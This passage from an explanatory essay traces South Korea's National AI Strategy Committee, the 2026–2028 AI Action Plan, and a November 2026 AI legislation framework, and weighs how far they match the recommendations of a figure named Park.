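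The procedure was further from his ideal. President Lee Jae-myung's government launched the National AI Strategy Committee on 8 September 2025. In its first three months the committee held about a hundred meetings, including an overnight debate, and by November it had a draft covering twelve areas from computing infrastructure to defence. The committee and the science ministry issued the AI Action Plan for 2026 to 2028 the following February. The German consultation had opened with questions, but the Korean plan started from the goal of making the country one of the world's top three AI powers. It presents AI mainly as a way to restore economic growth, and in 2022 Park had criticised that kind of thinking about GDP. Other parts of the plan, such as training AI specialists, resemble his advice, but so many people were asking for the same things that the resemblance is not evidence of his influence.

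On 6 November 2026, trying to bring some order to AI law, the committee adopted a framework that all ministries are to consult before they propose AI legislation and that gives the Basic Act priority, according to 박 (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*. Agreeing on a direction before writing laws is close to what Park had been recommending, though the Basic Act had already been in force for more than nine months.
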